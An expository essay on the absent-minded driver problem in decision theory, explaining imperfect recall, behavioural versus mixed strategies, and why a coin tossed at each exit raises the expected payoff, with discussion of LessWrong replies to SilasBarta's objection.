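# Can it harm an agent to know its own decision? The absent-minded driver and the value of information under imperfect recall

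## The forgetful driver and the question about his coin

The absent-minded driver is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published it in 1997 in *Games and Economic Behavior*, which printed several replies in the same issue. The agent in the problem forgets things and knows in advance that he will. Decision theorists had mostly ignored such agents. An agent with a reliable memory never needs to toss a coin to choose well, and a plan that was best when he made it is still best when he carries it out. The driver does sometimes need a coin to choose well, and his plan may no longer be best when he carries it out.

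Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, put him in a bar late at night, planning his way home. He has to take the highway and get off at the second exit. Home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both exits he cannot turn back, and he spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. The exits look alike to him: on reaching one he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. He knows all this about himself while he is still in the bar. (Readers who find it hard to believe that anyone could lose count at two may think of the seventeenth exit, as Piccione and Rubinstein suggest.)

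The numbers are utilities, which measure how much the driver wants each outcome on a scale that lets him weigh risks. A gamble's expected utility, or expected payoff, is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. An agent who maximises expected utility chooses the option for which this sum is highest. With these payoffs, the driver is indifferent between the motel for certain and a gamble with a 1/4 chance of home and a 3/4 chance of the disastrous area, since both have an expected utility of 1.

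If he could tell the exits apart, he would continue at the first, leave at the second and collect his 4. Because he can't, whatever he settles on for one exit also applies to the other. A *rule* is what he settles on for every exit he meets, and an *act* is what he does at one exit on one occasion, either leaving or continuing. A *pure rule* involves no chance, and he has only two. "Always leave" takes him off the highway at the first exit, for a payoff of 0. "Always continue" takes him to the motel, for a payoff of 1. Neither gets him home, so the best pure rule gives him 1.

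### What the driver has lost

Game theorists draw a problem like this as a tree, in which each fork is a point where the agent or chance makes a move and each path from root to tip is one way the evening can go. They group the agent's decision points into *information sets*, each made up of points that he cannot tell apart when he reaches one of them. He knows the whole tree throughout. When he reaches a decision point, he also knows which set it belongs to but not which point in the set it is, though he may form a belief about that. Every point in a set has to offer the same options, because otherwise he could use the options to work out where he was. The driver's tree has two decision points, the two exits, and both are in a single information set. His plan can include an instruction for the set but not for a particular point in it, so he cannot plan to continue at the first exit and leave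 at the second, although he can wish for this in the bar.

A card player who has not seen her opponent's hand also lacks information, but she never had it. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) distinguishes her situation, imperfect information, from the driver's. He has *imperfect recall*, which means that at some point he lacks information he held earlier, including information about what he did. Piccione and Rubinstein have an exact test for this. It compares the agent's experience at different decision points, meaning the sequence of information sets he has been in and the acts he has taken on the way. An agent with *perfect recall* has the same experience at every point in any one information set. The driver fails the test. At the first exit, his experience has one entry, "at an exit". At the second, it has three: "at an exit", "continued", "at an exit". These experiences differ even though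 the two points share an information set, and the information he has lost is that he has already made a choice.

The driver also forgets in an unusual way. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, compare his problem with the match-nature game. Chance moves left or right with equal probability, and the agent sees which. He can stop there for a payoff of 2, or go on, in which case he forgets what he saw and must then name a side. He does best by naming the side chance chose. This agent forgets something important, but he never has to wonder whether he has already faced the same choice. The driver does, because two of his indistinguishable points lie on the same path, one after the other. Piccione and Rubinstein named this kind of imperfect recall *absentmindedness*. *Imperfect-Recall Games* measures its degree by counting how many points on a single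 path fall in the same information set. The degree is two for the driver, and at least seventeen in the version with the seventeenth exit.

The driver need not have a medical memory problem. Piccione and Rubinstein remark that he might picture every exit perfectly and still be unable to work out that this one is the seventeenth. They also cite the mathematician John Isbell, who in 1957 treated the decision maker as an organisation whose agents have the same interests but act at different times. The organisation has to keep their instructions simple or cannot get messages between them. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) adds cases from computing, such as a program that has to discard private data after using it, or one that runs in many copies that do not share information. Piccione and Rubinstein do exclude outside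 aids to memory, because a driver who could drop a pebble into the ashtray at each exit would get home every time.

### Where he tosses the coin

Piccione and Rubinstein first tell the story without chance. They then let the driver randomise, and it matters where he does so.

Suppose he tosses a fair coin in the bar, takes "always continue" on heads and "always leave" on tails, and sticks to the result all night. This is a *mixed strategy*, a single random draw at the start that selects a pure rule for the whole journey. It earns him 0.5 on average, halfway between the payoffs of 1 for the motel and 0 for the disastrous area. Changing the odds can't earn him more than 1, because every mixed strategy averages these two payoffs. As Halpern and Pass observe, neither pure rule ever ends at home, so no mixture of them can either. A mixed strategy is also odd for a forgetful agent, because he has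 to remember the result of the toss from exit to exit. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) sets mixed strategies aside for that reason.

Now suppose he carries the coin with him and tosses it at each exit he reaches. This is a *behavioural strategy*, which makes a new, independent random draw every time he reaches the information set. With the same fair coin, his expected payoff is now 1.25. If *p* is the probability that he continues at an exit, the pure rules are p = 0 and p = 1, and the best rule is p = 2/3, with an expected payoff of 4/3. (The arithmetic comes later, with the explanation of why a coin beats every fixed choice.) These are all *planned payoffs*, the expected payoffs he calculates before he sets off.

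The driver in Schwarz (2008), *The Absentminded Driver*, can choose from a selection of biased coins. Ideally she would toss one that favours continuing at the first exit and one that favours leaving at the second. Since she cannot tell the exits apart, she has to use the same bias at both, so even the best coin is a compromise. Her two choices are linked, although neither causes the other. Newcomb's problem has a similar link, because someone has predicted the agent's choice and arranged the prizes to suit the prediction. The LessWrong reference entry *absent minded driver dilemma* points out that the driver's problem needs no predictor, since the link comes entirely from the driver's own imperfect memory.

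A coin rarely gives an agent an advantage. With perfect recall an agent never has a strict reason to randomise, as Tewolde and colleagues note. Forgetting alone does not give him one either, because in any decision problem without absentmindedness some pure strategy does at least as well as every random one. Piccione and Rubinstein credit that result to Isbell. The driver should clearly use a coin if he has one, but we should not assume that he does. In their reply to the critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein insist that the availability of random devices "is not at all obvious", and that the problem is most puzzling without them.

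### Two ways of knowing one's decision

The reason the coin helps is less clear. In a comment on Wei Dai's 2009 LessWrong post "The Absent-Minded Driver", SilasBarta objected to the random part of the answer. He held that adding randomness to a procedure cannot improve it. But continuing two times in three, he said, is the same as deciding always to continue and then letting a random disturbance reverse the decision one time in three. He granted that the problem deletes the driver's knowledge of which intersection he is at, but asked, "How does it help to further delete knowledge of what my decision is?"

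An agent can normally ignore knowledge it has no use for, so having that knowledge should do no harm. The driver is badly off because he does not know where he is, yet he seems to do better by arranging not to know what he will do either. The second piece of ignorance appears to offset part of the harm done by the first.

Before anyone can answer, "what my decision is" needs sorting out, because there are two things it could mean.

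Knowing one's own decision could mean knowing the act. A driver who always continues can say in the bar exactly what he will do at each exit, but a driver who tosses a coin finds out only at the exit, when the coin lands. Even then he learns only about that toss, and still does not know what he did at an earlier exit, if there was one, or what he will do at a later one. SilasBarta saw that the coin takes away this knowledge. The coin also raises the driver's expected payoff by 1/3 over the best pure rule. Does that gain come from his ignorance of his coming act, or from something else the coin provides, with the ignorance only a side effect?

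The driver's decision could also mean the rule he follows, which he still knows if he tosses a coin. The driver who tosses it knows that he continues with probability 2/3 just as well as the other driver knows that he always continues. He could lose this knowledge too, if he forgot at the exit which rule he had chosen in the bar, but that would be a further lapse of memory, unrelated to the coin.

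Game theorists usually assume, often without saying so, that players know their own strategies. Halpern and Pass argue that with perfect recall this assumption makes almost no difference. An agent who forgot his plan could work out the best one again wherever he found himself, and if several were equally good, any of them would do. They show that this fails with imperfect recall, using a symmetrical version of the match-nature game in which stopping gives 2, naming the correct side gives 3, and naming the wrong side gives −6. The agent now has two equally good plans: go on only after "left" and then name left, or go on only after "right" and then name right. Each gives 2.5 on average, because he gets 3 half the time and stops for 2 the other half. But if he goes on and cannot remember which plan he chose, he doesn't know which side to name, and an even guess gives −1.5 on average. They suggest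 that a prudent agent might therefore stop in both cases and get 2, which is half a point less than he would average if he remembered his plan.

The driver doesn't have that problem, because only one rule is best for him and he can work out p = 2/3 again at any exit, as long as he remembers the map and the payoffs. His difficulty is that he can infer something about where he is from knowing his rule. If he knows that he always leaves, he can be certain he is at the first exit, because he would never have reached the second. If he knows that he always continues, he may well be at the second exit already, where leaving is worth 4. His belief about his location therefore depends on what he knows about his rule, and seems to give him a reason to abandon the rule he started with.

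The game tree does not represent what the driver knows about his own strategy, so we cannot use it to determine what he should do with that knowledge. Its information sets show only which exits he cannot tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Joseph Halpern with trying to fill this gap, and by the end of the 1997 exchange they counted "strategy recall" among the details that an analysis of such problems must include. The driver's knowledge of his rule therefore raises the questions of what he should believe about his location, given that rule, and whether that belief can ever be a good reason to depart from the plan he made in the bar.

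## Why a coin beats every fixed choice

Decision theorists have a short proof that an agent who maximises expected utility never does strictly better by tossing a coin. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, illustrates it with a traveller choosing between two flight itineraries. The quick one has a tight connection, so it is worth 1 to her if the first leg is on time and 0 if it is late. She puts the chance of a delay at 0.2, which gives the quick itinerary an expected utility of 0.8. Suppose the slow one is worth 0.6. Tossing a fair coin between them gives her an expected utility of 0.7, so she should book the quick one.

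The same goes for any number of options and any odds. Let the options have expected utilities V₁ to Vₙ, and let the agent pick option i with probability rᵢ. Her expected utility is then r₁V₁ + r₂V₂ + … + rₙVₙ. If M is the largest of the V's, this sum can't exceed M, because the probabilities add up to 1. So choosing the best option outright does at least as well as the coin. The two are equal only if every option the coin might select has expected utility M.

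The proof assumes that an option is worth the same whether the agent picks it or a coin picks it for her. *Why Be Random?* (Icard 2019) gives a case where this fails, a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns your strategy before moving. Any fixed choice loses, but choosing each move with equal probability leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. The absent-minded driver has no opponent, so his coin must help him in some other way.

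### One probability, used twice

The driver's two pure rules are worth 0 and 1. If the proof covered his coin, a coin that continues with probability p would be worth (1 − p) × 0 + p × 1 = p, so it could never beat "always continue". That would be correct if he tossed the coin once, in the bar. But he tosses it at each exit, so he may toss it twice on one journey and get different results. He needs different results to get home, because he has to continue at the first exit and leave at the second.

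He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p. The tosses are independent, so he continues and then leaves with probability p(1 − p), and he continues both times with probability p². Multiplying each probability by its payoff gives

0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

*Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) has the same function, written as x² + 4x(1 − x). Without the p² term, its graph would be a straight line, which is always highest at one end, where the rule is pure. The p² term bends the line into an arch. The function equals 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)². The squared part is never negative, so the payoff reaches its maximum of 4/3 when that part is zero, at p = 2/3.

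| p | First exit | Home | Motel | Planned payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A fair coin gets him home most often, with a chance of 1/4, compared with 2/9 for the best coin (p = 2/3). But the best coin cuts his risk of the disastrous area from 1/2 to 1/3, and the extra nights at the motel are worth more to him than the few homecomings he gives up. Any p strictly between 1/3 and 1 beats the best pure rule, so the coin doesn't have to be very precise.

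Icard's general condition is that randomising can be strictly useful only if some mixture of two strategies is worth more than the average of their values, weighted in the same proportions. If the driver tosses a fair coin at each exit to decide whether to leave or continue, his expected payoff is 1.25, while the average value of always exiting and always continuing is 0.5.

### Which payoffs make a coin worthwhile

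Being absent-minded does not guarantee that a coin will help. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, work out the problem for general payoffs. Write a for the payoff at the first exit, b for the second exit and d for the motel. The planned payoff is then

(1 − p)a + p(1 − p)b + p²d = a + (b − a)p − (b − d)p².

When b is greater than d, the graph is an arch with its top at p = (b − a)/(2(b − d)). A coin is strictly better than both pure rules if this value of p is strictly between 0 and 1. It is above 0 when b is greater than a, and below 1 when a + b is greater than 2d. When b is at most d, the graph is straight or sags in the middle, so one of the pure rules is best.

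Both conditions make sense without the algebra. Suppose the driver always leaves, and consider letting him continue on very rare occasions. On such an occasion he will almost certainly leave at the next exit, so he exchanges a for b, which is a good exchange if b is greater than a. Now suppose he always continues, and consider letting him leave on very rare occasions. When he does leave, he is about equally likely to do it at either exit, so he exchanges the motel for an even chance of a or b. This is worth doing if the average of a and b is greater than d. (If both conditions hold, b has to be greater than d as well, so it needs no separate check.)

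In the standard case the average of 0 and 4 is 2, which is more than the motel's 1. Zollman's version has a philosophy professor looking for the turning after the second of two identical barns, with payoffs of 0, 3 and 1, so the average of the first two is 1.5. She should continue with probability 3/4, which gives her an expected payoff of 9/8, only 1/8 more than she would get by always continuing. If home were worth 2 to her, the average would equal the value of the motel and the formula would give p = 1, so a coin would not help her even though her memory would be just as bad.

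Levati and colleagues use payoffs of 1, 5 and 2, each 1 higher than in the standard version. The best p is still 2/3, and the coin still raises the expected payoff by 1/3, from 2 to 2⅓. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, the second exit has a payoff of 1 and the other outcomes have 0. Both pure rules then earn 0, while the best coin, a fair one, earns 1/4 on average.

### Isbell's result

Isbell showed in 1957 that without absentmindedness, some pure rule does at least as well as any behavioural strategy. Piccione and Rubinstein prove this and also show that in any problem with absentmindedness, one can choose the payoffs at the ends of the tree, without changing anything else, so that some behavioural strategy does strictly better than every pure rule.

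To prove the part about problems without absentmindedness, take any behavioural strategy and pick one information set. No path passes through this set twice, so the probability of any path contains at most one factor that comes from the agent's draw there. Keep the rest of the strategy as it is. The expected payoff then has the form

q₁G₁ + q₂G₂ + … + G,

where the q's are the probabilities of the acts available at that set and none of the G's depends on them. The q's add up to 1, so the earlier argument about averages applies, and the agent loses nothing by always taking the act with the largest G. Have him do so, then go on to the next information set and repeat the step. After the last set he has a pure rule, and his payoff has not fallen at any stage.

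The first step of this argument fails for the driver. One of his paths passes through the information set twice, so its probability contains two factors from the same draw, and the payoff no longer has that form.

The proof for problems with absentmindedness is even shorter. Some path passes through an information set twice. Every decision point offers at least two acts, so there is also a path on which the agent acts differently on the two visits. Let that path have a payoff of 1 and every other path a payoff of 0. A pure rule makes him act the same way on both visits, so he never follows that path and always gets 0. If he gives every act a positive probability, he sometimes follows it, so his expected payoff is above 0. This construction, applied to the driver's tree, produces the version of Tewolde and colleagues, with payoffs of 0, 1 and 0.

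The proposition guarantees only that such payoffs exist. The agent may face different ones, as Zollman's professor would if home were worth no more than 2.

### Why ordinary forgetting is not enough

An agent can be worse off for forgetting something and still have no use for a coin. In the symmetrical match-nature game, an agent who goes on has to name a side after forgetting which one chance chose. If he goes on more often after "left" than after "right", left is the likelier answer whenever he has to name a side, so he should always name it. If he goes on more often after "right", he should always name right, and if he goes on equally often after both, either name is as good as the other. He gains nothing by naming a side at random in any of these cases, because he has to name a side at most once in a game and so never needs to give two different answers to the same question.

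Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, distinguish forgetful agents from absent-minded ones by how many rules they have. A forgetful agent has a separate rule for each decision, even if he can't remember how an earlier one turned out, while an absent-minded agent uses one rule more than once. In one example, a player called Bob has to submit a move in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, by which time he has forgotten what he submitted. He still knows whether he is submitting or confirming, so he can have a different rule for each. In another example, Bob has to decide whether to turn over a penny that is lying heads up. He leaves it, sees heads, can't remember whether he has had his turn, and decides again. He has to use the same rule both times.

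Suppose the driver could tell the exits apart and continued with probability x at the first and y at the second. His expected payoff would be 4x(1 − y) + xy, or 4x − 3xy. This is linear in each probability when the other is fixed, so tossing a coin at either exit would not help him. He does best with x = 1 and y = 0, which earns him 4. Absentmindedness forces x and y to be the same number p, which rules out that combination and turns xy into p².

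In larger problems too, the expected payoff of a behavioural strategy is always a polynomial in the agent's probabilities. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, show how to build a one-player game for any polynomial. Chance selects one of the polynomial's terms, each with equal probability, and the agent then faces one decision point for each factor in that term. A term such as xy takes the agent through two different information sets, while x² takes the agent through the same set twice, which is absentmindedness. Similarly, a third indistinguishable exit would add a p³ term to the driver's payoff. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* also links absentmindedness to higher powers, and notes that these powers can make it necessary to randomise.

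Repeated visits matter only if their payoffs combine in a way that makes the graph of expected payoff curved. Icard gives an example without exits, in which a driver who can't remember his past actions meets 35 stop signs. At each sign there is a 1 in 10 chance that a patrol officer is watching, and a ticket costs 20, so driving through costs 2 on average. Each stop damages the car more than the one before, and K stops cost 1.1 to the power K in total.

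If the driver always drives through, he can expect to lose 70, and if he always stops, about 28.1. A driver who could keep count would stop 32 times and drive through 3 times, losing about 27.1. The driver with no memory can't keep count, but he can use a weighted coin to drive through each sign with probability 0.1. This lowers his expected loss to about 27.4, which is most of the possible reduction. If every stop added the same loss, his expected total would change linearly with the probability of driving through, and the coin would do no better than the best fixed choice.

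### What survives of expected-utility theory

The driver's use of a coin is consistent with the part of expected-utility theory that deals with preferences. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that his preferences over all lotteries on the possible outcomes satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so he ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The coin gives him a 1/3 chance of the disastrous area, a 2/9 chance of home and a 4/9 chance of the motel. This lottery is worth 4/3 to him, and it would be worth the same if somebody offered it to him in the bar.

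His memory affects which lotteries he can bring about. If he follows a pure rule or tosses a coin once in the bar, he can end up only in the disastrous area or at the motel. Tossing at each exit gives him a further lottery for each value of p, in which his chance of getting home is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. Zollman counts the case as a victory for randomisation "but not really for 'mixing'", because the coin lets the driver reach an outcome that neither pure rule can produce.

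The proof about averages also holds if its options are complete rules. If the driver tossed a coin in the bar to choose between p = 1/2 and p = 2/3, he would get the average of 5/4 and 4/3, which is less than the 4/3 he would get by choosing p = 2/3 outright. SilasBarta's claim that randomness cannot improve a procedure is correct in the sense that a lottery over procedures is never better than the best procedure in it. The rule p = 2/3 can itself be treated as a lottery over sequences of acts, and the proof then correctly implies that some sequence is worth at least 4/3. Continuing and then leaving is worth 4. The driver cannot choose that sequence, but under the rule p = 2/3 he follows it two times in nine.

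## Whether ignorance or variation does the work

SilasBarta asked how the driver, who already doesn't know where he is, could benefit from also not knowing what he will do. Tossing an ordinary coin keeps him ignorant of his act until the coin lands, but it also lets him act differently at the two exits on a single journey, which this section calls "variation". Because the coin provides both ignorance and variation, its success can't show which of them raises his expected payoff by 1/3. The payoffs from arrangements that provide one without the other can show this.

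### The replies to SilasBarta

JGWeissman gave the most direct answer in the 2009 thread. The driver's best sequence is to continue at the first exit and leave at the second. He can never follow it if he knows exactly what he will do at an exit but not which exit he is at, because he will do the same thing at both. Giving up that knowledge makes the best sequence possible, but not certain. JGWeissman thought "the possibility of performing the best sequence" was worth more to the driver than knowing which sequence he would follow.

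On this view the driver makes a trade and comes out ahead. Always continuing takes him to the motel for certain. Compared with that, the best coin earns him 3 more on the 2/9 of journeys that end at home and 1 less on the 1/3 that end in the disastrous area, for a net gain of 3 × 2/9 − 1 × 1/3 = 1/3. But this sum doesn't include knowledge. JGWeissman showed that the driver loses some knowledge and gains a sequence, but it does not follow that he gains the sequence by losing the knowledge.

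Tyrrell_McAllister proposed not thinking of the method as random. For example, a painter with a very poor short-term memory has to move white marbles from one urn to another, painting each one red or blue, and very nearly two thirds must end up red. She can't remember how many she has painted or in which colours. For each marble, she could use a pseudo-random number generator (a program whose output looks random but follows from a fixed starting value) to get a number between 0 and 1, and paint the marble red if the number is below 2/3. Or she could fill a box with one poker chip per marble, two thirds of them red, then take out a chip for each marble and copy its colour.

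JGWeissman objected that the chips were just her memory, kept outside her head. Tyrrell_McAllister replied that the same was true of the generator. Something in it must keep track of the marbles as they go by, or it would produce the same number every time.

The driver would do better with a box holding one chip marked "continue" and one marked "leave", from which he draws blind at each exit without putting the chip back. Half the time he draws "continue" first, then "leave" at the second exit, and gets home. Otherwise he leaves at the first exit. He earns 2 on average, against 1.25 with a fair coin. The extra 0.75 comes from the missing chip, which records that he has passed an exit, just like the pebble in the ashtray that Piccione and Rubinstein ruled out. He would get home every time if he could stack the chips in order, or if he could use a pseudo-random generator with a starting value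 chosen to produce "continue" and then "leave".

A coin keeps no such record. DonGeddis pointed out that the painter could use a source of real randomness, such as quantum decay, which has no extra memory in it. JGWeissman didn't think this mattered much, because such a source can still give different outputs on different occasions, which is part of what memory does. On this view, a random source is a memory whose owner doesn't know how its contents match what she wanted to remember. This stretches the word "memory" a good deal, since a fresh toss at the second exit is independent of everything that happened at the first. Because it keeps no record, a random source resembles memory only in that its outputs can vary.

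The marbles also make chance look more dependable than it is for the driver. With 900 marbles, the generator gives the painter 600 red ones on average, and the actual number typically differs from that by about 14. Tyrrell_McAllister could therefore say that the result she needs from the generator is nearly certain and not random in any important sense. The driver makes at most two draws and needs them in the right order, which happens only two times in nine with the best coin.

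SilasBarta liked the marbles, and had used the method when playing the computer game *Alpha Centauri*. Keeping count of his units was tedious, so he chose new ones roughly at random, favouring the types he wanted most.

### The forbidden method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, also replied. In *Worse Than Random* (2008) he had argued that randomness does not improve a method by itself. If adding randomness helps, some step must have been doing worse than random, and anyone who can see this should be able to use the same knowledge to find a still better method without randomness. In his example, a lockpicker keeps entering 0-0-0-0 on a lock with 160,000 combinations. She would do better to enter combinations at random, which takes 160,000 tries on average, and better still to go through them in order, which takes about 80,000 because she never repeats one. Yudkowsky made exceptions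 for clever adversaries and for cases where using all one's knowledge would take too much computation.

He told SilasBarta that the driver seemed to belong to a separate class of cases in which randomness is "useful". If the driver could remember his past acts, a simple fixed method would do better than randomness. Under the terms of the problem he can't, and every fixed method still available to him is stupid. A lockpicker with no memory would be in the same position. She couldn't search in order because she wouldn't know which combination she had tried last. Any fixed rule would have her enter the same combination forever, so the best she could do is enter combinations at random.

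Wei Dai answered that he didn't think anyone had forbidden the good method in order to make random ones look good. Memory is a limited resource, and a decision theory should handle agents who run short of it.

Yudkowsky's reply explains why the fixed rules can be improved on, but forbidding the best method does not always make a coin useful. When home is worth only 2, for example, the coin doesn't help. Similarly, Yudkowsky notes that if the lock's combination changes every second, entering 0-0-0-0 over and over is as good as guessing at random. The lockpicker's random guesses help only when repeating a failed combination is worse than trying a different one.

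### Jaynes's principle

SilasBarta's objection resembles a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes stated about randomness. The commenter orthonormal brought up the principle and tried to limit it, saying that randomness shouldn't help anyone find out what is true, but that choosing acts at random is different. Orthonormal admitted being a little uncomfortable with how vague this distinction was. SilasBarta replied that his worry went beyond Jaynes's principle, because noise between a decision and the resulting act shouldn't help either.

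Jaynes's wording is broader than orthonormal's. As Icard quotes it, for every randomised way of doing something there is a non-randomised way that "yields better results from the same data, but requires more thinking". This covers acts as well as beliefs, so it applies to the driver, and it is false of him. He already knows the better way is to continue and then leave. He lacks the data to tell whether he has passed an exit, and he can't get it by thinking harder. Icard argues that randomising can help any agent with a limited memory, even one who can work out the best course of action without effort.

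The limit that orthonormal proposed also fails for agents with little memory. Icard describes an agent who must work out which of two coins somebody is tossing. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 90%, and at the start they are equally likely. The agent sees every toss but can remember only its current guess. The best fixed rule is to guess the 99% coin first, switch at the first tails and never switch back. After 100 tosses, the agent's guess is right about 68% of the time. But either coin will land tails sooner or later, so by 500 tosses the guess is barely better than chance.

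The best random rule also switches on tails, but on each heads it switches back with a probability of about 0.03. After more than a few dozen tosses, it is right at least 77% of the time, however many follow. So randomness can help an agent find out what is true.

Randomizing helps here for much the same reason as on the highway. A fixed rule has to treat every heads alike. If the agent never switches back, it stays with the 90% coin. If it always switches back, its guess depends only on the latest toss and is right (0.99 + 0.10)/2 = 54.5% of the time. The agent does best to switch back occasionally, and because it can't count heads, it can only do so at random.

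### A lottery drawn twice

The comments under *Worse Than Random* contain a more general explanation. One commenter had restated Yudkowsky's claim more carefully, saying that if the environment responds only to what you do, and not to how you decide it, then any method you can improve by adding randomness can be improved further by removing the randomness. This claim is false for the driver, even though his payoffs depend only on what he does.

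Another commenter offered a simpler counterexample. A powerful being called Omega makes a copy of you and asks each of you to say "zero" or "one". You both get $10 unless you say the same number. You don't know which copy you are, and you can't communicate. If you make a fixed choice, your copy makes the same one, and you both lose. If you each toss a fair coin, you win half the time. Neither of you has forgotten anything, so the coin is not making up for a lost memory. As with the driver, one rule has to produce two different acts.

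A further comment under the post suggested that randomisation can stand in for memory quite generally, and asked how to understand why. The reply starts with a single choice between two acts, A and B, where a lottery between them is never better than both. But if an agent meets the same choice twice and can't remember the first time, a fixed choice gives it A twice or B twice, while a lottery drawn afresh each time can also give it one of each. The agent may prefer the lottery because of that extra outcome, which in the driver's case includes getting home.

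The same reply compares randomness with an observation. An agent can follow one constant rule and still act differently in different places if it observes something different in each. Good evidence is reliably connected with the place, so the agent can use it to choose the act that suits the place. A coin can also make the acts differ, but because it has no connection with the place, they come in the right order only by luck.

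Wei Dai treated the coin this way in his post on the driver. He wrote the driver's decision procedure as a function that takes a random string as input at each exit. The best function returns "leave" for one third of the possible strings. The function stays fixed while its input varies, and the driver can know the function completely.

In another thread, a commenter quoted SilasBarta's comparison of randomness to a poison that can benefit you only if you use it on others. Someone replied that if your memory is imperfect, your past and future selves count as others. This is true in one respect, because the driver at one exit can't agree with the driver at the other on who should do what. But the two drivers want the same outcome and aren't trying to outguess each other, so the driver gains nothing by being hard to predict, unlike a player of rock-paper-scissors.

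### Separating ignorance from variation

The driver's problem is simple enough that we can change one feature at a time. In each arrangement below, the payoffs are still 0, 4 and 1, and the driver still can't remember whether he has passed an exit.

| Arrangement | What he knows in the bar about his acts | Can they differ on one journey? | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | The whole journey | No | 1 |
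| One hidden draw for both exits, 2/3 for "continue" | Only the odds | No | 2/3 |
| A fresh toss at each exit, p = 2/3 | Only the odds | Yes | 4/3 |
| A red sign and a blue sign | His act at each colour | Yes | 2 |
| Two fair tosses, known after he fixes their meaning | The whole journey | Yes | 1.25 |
| Two fair tosses, known before he fixes their meaning | The whole journey | Yes | 2.5 |

SilasBarta described the best coin as a decision always to continue, which a random disturbance reverses one time in three. The payoff depends on whether the disturbance occurs separately at each exit or once for the whole journey. Suppose a passenger makes a single random draw in the bar and keeps the result to herself. She will say "continue" at every exit they reach with probability 2/3, or "leave" with probability 1/3, and the driver will do as she says. His expected payoff is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3.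 As with any mixed strategy, no change in the odds could raise it above 1.

In the bar, this driver is as unsure of what he will do at the first exit as the driver who carries the best coin, but he earns half as much. SilasBarta was therefore right about a disturbance that strikes once for the whole journey, which makes the driver ignorant of what he will do but gains him nothing.

The behavioural strategy that earns 4/3 has the driver make a fresh toss at each exit. The driver still continues at the first exit with probability 2/3, but can now act differently at the second.

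Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide which exit gets a red sign and which gets a blue one. The driver knows about the signs but not their order. He adopts the rule "continue at red, leave at blue". If red comes first, he leaves at the second exit and gets home. If blue comes first, he leaves at once and ends up in the disastrous area. His expected payoff is 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 0 = 2.

This driver knows in the bar what he will do at a sign of either colour, and as soon as he sees a sign he knows what he is about to do. He is better informed about his acts than the driver with the coin, and his expected payoff is higher by 2/3. A coin would not help him. If he continued with probability x at red and y at blue, his expected payoff would be 2x + 2y − 3xy. This is linear in each probability when the other is fixed, so some pure rule is best, and the best pure rules give an expected payoff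 of 2.

The driver doesn't need to learn where he is to benefit from the signs. Red is equally likely to be at either exit, and the opposite rule, "continue at blue, leave at red", earns the same 2. On his actual rule he sees red only at the first exit, because if blue comes first he leaves before reaching red. He could work this out when he sees red, but he would do just as well if he didn't.

Now suppose the two signs always match. A fair coin decides whether both are red or both are blue, and the driver still follows the rule "continue at red, leave at blue". He knows his act at each sign as well as before, but his act no longer varies within a journey. He goes to the motel half the time and to the disastrous area the other half, so his expected payoff falls from 2 to 0.5.

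Suppose someone tosses a fair coin for each exit before the journey and leaves it there for the driver to see when he arrives. The driver decides in the bar to continue on heads and leave on tails. He reaches the motel if both coins show heads, gets home if the first shows heads and the second tails, and leaves at the first exit if the first shows tails. His expected payoff is (1 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.25, the same as if he tossed a fair coin himself at each exit.

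Suppose that after he has fixed what each face means, and can't change it, somebody tells him how both coins landed. He then knows in the bar exactly how his evening will go, but he still earns 1.25 on average. Complete knowledge of his acts has not reduced the coin's benefit.

If he learns the results before he decides which face means "continue", he can use them. When the coins show different faces, he lets the face at the first exit mean "continue" and gets home. When they show the same face, he lets it mean "continue" and goes to the motel. All he has to remember on the road is which face means what. His expected payoff is 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 1 = 2.5, twice what he earns without the foreknowledge. (When the faces match, the exits look alike again and he is back in the original problem. If he also had a coin of his own to toss, he could then expect 4/3 instead of 1.)

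Ignorance of his act is therefore not enough to give the driver the gain, and he can have the gain without it. On the original highway, the exits look the same and he has no chips, signs or coins waiting for him there. Only the result of a toss he has not yet made can differ between exits, and he can't know that result beforehand. His ignorance is a side effect of his only source of variation. Deleting the knowledge does not help, which answers SilasBarta's question.

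### Knowing the act and knowing the journey

JGWeissman could object that his reply was about sequences of acts, and the driver with the two signs doesn't know his sequence. The driver knows what he will do at red and at blue, but not which comes first, so in the bar he can't say whether he will get home. Perhaps he still benefits from not knowing his whole journey, even though he knows what he will do at each sign.

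If both coins are tossed in advance, a driver who knows how they landed and what each face means can predict every act of the evening. On some evenings he can correctly predict that he will get home, so getting home does not depend on his not knowing the sequence.

JGWeissman's reply that the driver does better to accept uncertainty about his journey holds for the highway as Piccione and Rubinstein describe it. If the driver can work out his whole journey in the bar from his rule and the map, his rule leaves nothing to chance, so he will do the same thing at both exits and never get home. He has a chance of getting home only if he can't predict his journey with certainty.

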